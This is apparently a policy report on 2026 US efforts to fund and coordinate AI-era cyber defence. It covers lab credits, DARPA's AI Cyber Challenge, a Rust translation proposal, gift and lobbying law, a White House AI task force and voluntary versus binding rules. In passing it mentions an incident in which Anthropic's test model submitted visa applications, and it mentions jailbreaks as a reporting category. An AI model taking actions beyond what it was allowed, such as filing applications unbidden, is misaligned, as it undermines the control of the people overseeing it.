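Credits cost a lab less than their face value and can be spent only on that lab's models. They work well for scanning, but they can't pay for a maintainer to take a month off work to check patches. Anthropic's next fund, worth $35 million in credits, comes closer to meeting that need. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it will support patching, automation that other projects can copy, and defenses against whole classes of attack.

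Companies can also lend engineers. The founding members of Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June 2026, contribute staff as well as money. Akrites is a shared team that repairs flaws in important open-source software and follows a single disclosure procedure. On an Openwall mailing list, one participant worried that it would duplicate the private list Linux distributors already use to coordinate fixes. Another replied that the two work at different stages. The White House announced Gold Eagle less than three weeks after Akrites launched, so maintainers had two new bodies to deal with.

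OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the $1 billion in subsidised models, training and technical support that the company promised small infrastructure operators in September. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI will work with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the Multi-State ISAC, which lost its federal funding in 2025. OpenAI is now supplying some of the help that taxpayers used to fund, and it can change its terms at any time.

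The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually outspend every other donor in the field. When Zaremba set out its plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI "resilience" but had not named the recipients. The plans cover four areas, including cybersecurity, where the focus is on organisations that can't afford strong defences. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead, and one percent of that would exceed everything Hewlett spent on its Cyber Initiative.

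The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, since it held about 26 percent of the company after a reorganization in October 2025. This matters far more to someone who tests OpenAI's models than to a rural hospital that needs better defenses. The AI Safety Fund, which supports independent evaluation among other work, has a similar problem. Its roughly $10 million came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, relies on donations and doesn't charge labs for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and credits from them.

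### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 the Biden administration launched a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran the competition. The administration offered up to $20 million in prizes, according to ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to help, and the Open Source Security Foundation advised the organisers.

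DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, so it knew which flaws the systems should find. The teams' systems then worked without human help. They earned points for submitting an input that triggered a flaw, a patch that removed it, or a correct judgement on a bug report. Faster and more accurate work earned more points. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic study of the contest, describes it as the largest so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind.

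Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal, which DARPA held at the DEF CON hacker conference (DARPA, 2024). The final ended in August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million. The table combines results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

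| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37 percent | 86 percent (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25 percent | 68 percent (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The two rounds used different programs, and AI models improved a great deal in between, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teams' own work. The real flaws are a harder test than the planted ones. The systems produced 11 patches for flaws in Java code, but none for the six they found in C, the language used for much infrastructure software.

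DARPA's best-known figure, $152 per task, is the average computing cost of each successful submission. It isn't the cost per flaw, because several teams could submit the same one. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found. That is still cheap compared with a professional audit, but it leaves out two years of salaries and the prizes that helped pay them.

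The teams had to publish their systems, so anyone can use them. DARPA and a federal health research agency then set aside $1.4 million for teams that applied the technology to important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 these teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000.

Infrastructure operators were slower to take up the tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, which its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed on internal permissions and reluctance to adopt new technology. DARPA briefed the health sector's coordinating council and introduced teams to operators, with mixed results. Trail of Bits did better with medical devices, working with the federal health department, hospitals and their suppliers.

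The challenge had several advantages over a White House pledge. DARPA had its own money, set the dates and published the scores, and the labs did not have to promise much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the finalists $1.05 million in credits for the final, less than 5 percent of what DARPA paid out in the semifinal and final. The labs would probably have built tools like these anyway, and Anthropic announced Mythos only eight months later. But the public got free systems that cost much less to run than the labs' own products.

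### The Great Refactor

The challenge's systems repair flaws one at a time. *The Great Refactor*, a proposal Bradley and Sastry wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, aims to remove an entire class of flaws.

In languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. An attacker who controls what the program writes there may be able to take it over. Bradley and Sastry use an estimate that such mistakes account for around 70 percent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program runs. The proposal is to have AI translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $1 a line.

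| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including 15 engineers to check translations | $69.9 million |
| Grants to maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, legal work and other overheads | $8.3 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside testing and rewards for reported flaws | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$98.2 million** |

Bradley and Sastry propose giving the work to a focused research organisation, a nonprofit with a single goal and a limited life. They think it would attract better engineers than a government office and could take private money. They want $50 million to $75 million from the government and 30 to 40 percent of the total from technology companies. NSA, CISA and Pentagon officials would sit on an advisory board with people from industry, and federal buyers would favour memory-safe software. The proposal gives foundations no set share, but if the government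 and industry both paid the minimum, foundations could realistically raise the remaining amount, about $19 million.

Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each fix costs $3,000. Preventing one flaw therefore saves $24,000 in expected damage and $3,000 in repairs, or $27,000 in total. To save $2 billion, the project would have to prevent about 74,000 memory flaws. If those are 70 percent of all the flaws, the code must contain roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines, and the whole estimate depends on that density. Even if attackers exploited only 0.05 percent of the flaws, the project would still save about $400 million.

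The staffing is harder to accept, because to read every translated line, each of the 15 engineers would have to get through more than 5,000 lines every working day for five years. They could only check samples, so the project would depend on automated tests to check that the new code does the same job as the old. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that existing tests may not be enough and plan to build better ones.

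Recent experience suggests that AI can handle the translation itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the developers of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with 22 million downloads a month, used AI to move it to Rust. But Bun belongs to Anthropic, and its developers chose the change and knew the code. A volunteer who has spent 20 years writing C may be unwilling or unable to maintain a Rust version. The federal government is also paying for research on translation. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million DARPA award to four universities for converting C to Rust.

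Old code may also be the wrong target. Google cut memory flaws from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in six years, mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Its engineers argued that old code gets safer with time, as people find and fix its flaws. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which weakens that argument.

Even if the proposal produced perfect translations, attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, and operators would still have to install the new versions. Log4j, which Bradley and Sastry cite as an example of a neglected project, had a different kind of flaw that Rust would not necessarily have prevented.

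### Gifts to agencies and money for lobbying

Suppose a foundation wants to give $5 million towards repairing software flaws that AI has found. It can give the money to a nonprofit that employs maintainers. Giving it to the government is harder, because an agency may not add private money to its budget unless a statute lets it accept gifts. Without such a statute, officials must pass the money to the general fund of the US Treasury, so it would not fund the repairs. This rule prevents donors from reviving programmes that Congress has refused to fund.

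The Treasury and Commerce departments have gift statutes, so they could in principle accept donations for Gold Eagle or CAISI. CISA's parent department needs specific permission in an appropriations law to accept gifts. Even a lawful gift can create a conflict of interest. For example, a lab that gave CAISI $1 million in credits would help pay for the examination of its own models. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the labs avoided most of this conflict by giving their credits to the teams.

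Donors generally can't supplement a federal employee's salary, and doing so can be a crime. Agencies can borrow specialists from universities and some nonprofits under a 1970 law on staff exchanges. These arrangements may bring in expertise that an agency could not afford, but they also give donors influence. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies through Horizon. Critics said that this gave one donor's concerns too much weight.

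Tax law limits what foundations may do to influence legislation. A private foundation pays a 20 percent tax on money it spends on lobbying, including grants it earmarks for that purpose. If it gave a group $200,000 to lobby Congress for the Great Refactor, it would owe $40,000, and much more if it didn't correct the mistake. It would not owe the tax for paying engineers to translate code, publishing a balanced study of the idea, or answering a congressional committee's written request for technical advice.

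The tax does not apply to efforts to influence executive decisions that involve no legislation. A foundation may therefore urge ONCD to invite maintainers to its meetings, or the Treasury to publish Gold Eagle's results. It can also give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. Charities that choose to have the tax authorities judge their lobbying by its cost can spend at most $1 million a year on it, and small ones much less, while AI labs have no spending limit.

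## Who convenes, who is invited and whether binding rules should follow

Other organizations can convene meetings too. OpenAI coordinated much of the PHP response in October, and the Hewlett Foundation plans to bring officials and companies together on threats to power grids and hospitals. But the White House can offer to speak for the rest of the government, so a lab that makes a promise there hopes to learn what the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department will do in return.

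### What makes a convener credible

Guests are more likely to trust a convener that is neutral, with nothing to gain if one guest does better than another. The convener also has to be competent enough to tell workable promises from those that only sound impressive, and it has to last long enough to check whether guests kept them. Its agencies also have to honour the commitments it makes on their behalf.

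Few conveners have all of these qualities. Hewlett has no contract or product at stake, but it can't stop the Commerce Department from restricting a model. The president can, but he is also the labs' customer, regulator and promoter. On the day the six companies signed the accord, he backed building more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

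As Frazier (2026) recounts in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, the White House had a cybersecurity coordinator under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, until the first Trump administration abolished the post in 2018. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in 2021 to fill the gap. But the law gave the director many duties and few powers that the president didn't already have, so the director's influence depends on the president's confidence. In May 2026, neither the director, Sean Cairncross, nor Treasury Secretary Bessent knew in advance that Trump would call off the signing of the AI order, so a company that had planned around either man's assurances would have been unprepared.

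Cairncross's expertise is also in dispute. He told senators that he had no technical background in cyber, and Frazier cites reports that some officials and companies thought him unsuited to lead on AI. The first national cyber director, a former NSA official, still endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin. A director can hire specialists, but Trump's budget would keep the office at 85 staff and cut its funding by $3 million.

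Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, the phrase it used in the 1970s to strengthen the US trade representative. That could settle disputes between departments, but it would do less to stop a president from changing his mind on the morning of a ceremony.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a new convener, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It is supposed to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson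 of the FTC. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Bessent as members.

| Task | Who runs it | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Following up the accord | Clayton and Cairncross | Companies that carry out the four layers of control |
| Incident reporting | Michael | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) |
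| Risk report | The president's science advisers | An assessment of cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models |
| Talks with infrastructure operators | Clayton and Kupor | Better ways to protect their systems |

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes on 12 February 2027. The last deadlines the companies accepted under the accord fall on 31 January, so if the task force disbands on schedule, it will have 12 days to find out whether the companies met them.

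Some of the leaders have experience that fits the job well. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board that inspects companies' financial auditors, from 2017 to 2020. Nobody inspects the auditors the accord relies on. Ferguson could explain how the FTC would treat joint safety work, which many company lawyers want to know. Together, these officials can speak for more of the government than ONCD can.

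Clayton and Michael are less convincing as neutral hosts. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that sometimes exploit software flaws. Michael's department is still in court with Anthropic, and he is building the system through which Anthropic would report its own models' misbehavior. A company in that position may tell him only what it expects him to find out anyway.

In its first action, the task force also went beyond an invitation and told labs to report incidents such as the visa applications by Anthropic's test model. Its leaders warned that late notice and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan. Gold calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Yet the first official meeting, two days after her article, did not cover any new laws or rules. The labs therefore have to guess what would happen if they refused,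 which makes the instruction closer to jawboning than to convening.

The risk report should be easier for outsiders to examine than the rest of the task force's work. The task force consists of officials, so FACA doesn't apply to it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will write the report, operates under FACA and normally meets in public. But the members Trump appointed in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. All three men's companies later signed the accord, and the report's subjects include "model control and accountability". Independent reviewers or a published dissent would make its conclusions easier to believe.

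### The December roundtable

For 9 December, the task force invited a different group, the companies that would suffer the attacks. *Dimon and IBM's Krishna join Vance for White House AI security talks* (Stan, 2026) lists guests including the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, IBM, FedEx, the warehouse owner Prologis, the power company Southern Company, California Water Service, Eastman Chemical and two associations. Vance planned to attend.

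These guests have different interests from the labs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan has compared paying AI labs for cyber defense to buying a fire extinguisher from arsonists. Operators also know things labs don't, such as how long a water company must wait before it can safely shut down a pump for an update.

An official described the meeting's purpose as building on existing coordination and discussing how to "harden our nation's critical infrastructure", which gives outsiders little to check. Officials had spent weeks planning the meeting, but Stan, writing just before it began, mentions no agreement that the guests were expected to make. A useful outcome would be small and specific, such as a named contact at each company for urgent warnings, or a deadline for operators to list the encryption their systems use.

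### The missing agencies

CISA already works with most of the invited sectors, yet Geller found it "nowhere to be seen" in the plans for the task force. It had been losing influence for months. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not received early access to Mythos when other agencies did and had never replaced its chief AI officer. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined ONCD's first calls with technology companies about the new models but reportedly had little influence on the response.

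Staff losses made this worse. The agency had already lost a third of its workforce when the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs and $707 million. An industry source told Axios that the cuts and uncertainty about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials.

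Trump's personal view of CISA may partly explain its absence. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. If so, its absence has little to do with AI, and a good plan from its staff might not bring it back.

In its defence, the administration has given CISA plenty to do. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the June order made CISA one of the agencies helping the Treasury set up the clearinghouse. The order also told CISA to issue security directives to civilian agencies. Andersen said that CISA would also use AI to protect its own networks, and he has told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people. Some experts also doubted that CISA had done much for critical infrastructure before the cuts.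 But an agency can issue a directive on time and still be unable to help anyone follow it. Lisa Perdelwitz, quoted in IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), worries that CISA's new programmes will be "administratively complete" without working in practice.

Officials rely on CAISI more than their orders suggest. The June order gives it no role, and it was told to take down its announcement of new testing agreements soon after publishing it, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A few weeks later, it was testing GPT-5.6 before OpenAI's wider release. Asked about the order, a White House spokesperson called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort." The Commerce Department declined to comment.

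The government had already tried another arrangement, which weakens that answer. According to NIST, CAISI's predecessor chaired a task force on AI testing in 2024 whose members included the Defense Department, the NSA, ten national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. It brought together people who knew how to test models and people who knew the threats. The Super Intelligence Force has more senior members, who will probably need staff with much the same expertise.

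### Who was not at the table

The largest AI developers attended most of the important meetings of 2026, and big banks and utilities attended some. Most smaller developers were not at the August briefing on the testing framework. The published guest list for the December roundtable includes no hospital executives, although officials worry about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals. It also includes no open-source maintainers, who will have to write many of the patches, and nobody at the roundtable could promise their time.

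States were missing too, though they own or oversee many of the water systems and hospitals at risk. They also write AI laws, which the administration has tried to limit. A December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to a task force. It singled out any that might compel developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration was therefore preparing to challenge some mandatory reporting to states less than a year before it asked labs to report to Washington voluntarily. It has a fair argument that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most, but inviting the people who write those rules could still have been useful.

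Inviting mainly large companies creates a risk of capture, in which the officials who should oversee an industry come to serve it. Some of the year's events fit that description. Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the accord that binds Meta. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks dropped his opposition to the June order after the White House shortened the review window. The center also points out that some developers have donated to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Politico called the shorter window the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

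But AI companies wanted different things. OpenAI supported the order that Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed, and Anthropic has asked for legislation. After Trump signed the shorter version, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Newsday. Companies also know which controls are technically possible, so a text drafted without their input might be unworkable.

Legislation does not remove the problem. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A better safeguard, for a pledge or a law, is to publish the drafts and show who asked for each change. NIST came close to this with the open workshops on its framework, but outsiders cannot see who asked for which changes to the accord.

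### The case for a small table

Six companies agreed on the accord within about a week. A meeting of 60 would have taken longer, partly because 60 participants make 1,770 pairs who might disagree, compared with 15 pairs among six.

Mancur Olson described a second advantage in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a shared warning system would cost $8 million and bring its members $60 million in benefits, divided equally. With six members, each gains $10 million, so any one of them would benefit even after paying the full cost. With 60, each gains $1 million, and no member would build the system alone. They would have to agree on how to share the cost, and each would be tempted to wait for the others.

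This is a good argument for a small meeting when the participants can do the work themselves. Six labs can agree to warn one another about a new kind of attack on their models. But they can't repair PHP or update a hospital's scanners, and a quick agreement among them may assign work to people who never heard about it.

A convener can keep a meeting small and still include more groups by inviting people who each represent many organizations. The December list included the head of the Independent Community Bankers of America, who represented small banks. The Open Source Security Foundation could similarly represent maintainers, and an association of state technology officials could represent the states. Adding these two representatives would hardly have slowed the meeting, since it took weeks to plan.

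### The dispute over binding rules

People who prefer convening to regulation argue first that it is fast. Labs release new models every few months, so a rule written for one generation may be useless for the next. Companies and officials can quickly change a voluntary standard if it turns out to be wrong, and they can learn what works before a legislature makes it compulsory.

Critics answer that a pledge reduces the pressure on lawmakers to act. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using surveys about environmental problems. They found that modest voluntary steps by companies reduced support for a law among citizens, activists and government officials. The surveys did not measure votes in Congress, but the result is consistent with the reason Segerson and Miceli gave for companies to volunteer.

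Opponents in Congress blocked a bill on AI safety reviews on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the accord. The critics would expect this, since a signing ceremony gives legislators an easy reason to wait. But the shared date doesn't prove that the accord stopped the bill, and the bill's opponents may well have blocked it anyway.

Critics also complain that pledges lapse when administrations change and don't bind anyone who refuses to sign. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on taking office and set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, the same White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the June order and a national security memorandum that followed it as signs of a more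 cautious approach. Newsday reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had to redo something it "hastily dismantled in its first year".

### What happened to earlier voluntary standards

| Subject | Voluntary stage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the electric grid | Industry standards from 1968 | Congress made them compulsory in 2005, after the 2003 blackout |
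| Pipeline cybersecurity | Federal guidelines for more than a decade | Binding directives in 2021, after the Colonial Pipeline attack |
| Reporting of cyber incidents | Companies could choose to tell CISA | A 2022 law, with the detailed rule still unfinished in early 2026 |
| Safety plans of AI labs | Company policies from 2023, and a joint promise in 2024 to publish them | A California law in force since January 2026 |
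| Cybersecurity of water systems | Guidance and free assessments | A federal attempt to require checks failed in 2023 |
| White House AI commitments of 2023 | Promises meant to last until regulation | No federal law on the same subjects |

The power grid offers the best support for trying standards out before making them binding. By 2005 power companies had decades of experience with rules on matters such as trimming trees near power lines, so Congress didn't have to invent any. It allowed the industry's own organisation to keep drafting standards, gave a federal regulator the power to approve or reject them, and set fines of up to $1 million a day. Requiring the regulator's approval also limits capture by the industry.

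The same history supports the critics. An Energy Department advisory group had recommended compulsory standards in 1998. Congress acted only after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated the voluntary standards. Pipeline regulation followed a similar course. The Transportation Security Administration relied on guidelines for years, then issued its first binding pipeline directive three weeks after the Colonial attack. Having waited for a disaster, it added detailed requirements in a hurry in July 2021. Operators complained that these didn't suit their equipment, and a year later the agency rewrote them to specify results instead of methods.

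The water sector shows how a lawsuit can stop a cybersecurity requirement. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, and two water industry associations joined them. A court put the requirement on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October. Many small utilities had a reasonable objection, since they weren't given enough money or staff to comply. A binding rule would have covered them all, but it wouldn't have paid for the engineers they needed.

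These six cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often pledges become law. In the first three, though, a serious incident preceded the binding rules. California is the exception, where legislators copied into law much of what the leading labs already claimed to do, including publishing their safety plans, and added fines of up to $1 million per violation.

California is also a partial counterexample to the complaint that law is slow. The governor signed the bill in September 2025, and its duties applied three months later because the legislature had written most of them into the text. By contrast, Congress's 2022 law on cyber incidents requires infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours but leaves CISA to define which companies and incidents are covered. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and in early 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen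 hoped for an announcement within weeks. He was also still considering how to set up an ISAC for AI.

Incident reporting looks like the best subject for a first binding federal rule on AI labs. The duty is simple, it doesn't depend on settling which technical controls work, and a voluntary system fails when a lab has something embarrassing to hide. California's law requires labs to report only some critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days, and probably wouldn't cover a test model that submits visa applications and hurts nobody. Michael's system can't by itself protect reports from lawsuits and FOIA requests, but a federal statute could, as the 2022 law does for infrastructure companies.

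The case for waiting is stronger for the controls inside a lab. Auditors haven't yet examined them under the accord, and a statute written now might lock in a method that fails on next year's models. Congress could set a date for deciding whether to legislate, so that the trial period doesn't continue until a disaster forces a decision.

### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. They will decide which AI bills reach a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The administration has shown little interest in signing an AI bill. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded in September that the US would keep its self-regulatory approach.

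That could change, since Trump has already changed his position on AI. A narrow bill has the best chance, especially one that labs can accept. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in June that safety frameworks should develop through "democratic institutions", according to Newsday. But a company can support legislation in general and still oppose every bill. The Brennan Center wants Congress to go further by setting testing standards and deciding who is in charge. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act could be a starting point.

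The new majority's committees will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. They could demand the unpublished testing framework, Gold Eagle's figures on patches, or the contracts between labs and their auditors. The administration might resist in court, and some of the material would have to stay secret. But a company that expects to explain its safety controls under oath in March has a stronger reason to get them working by January than the accord alone gives it.
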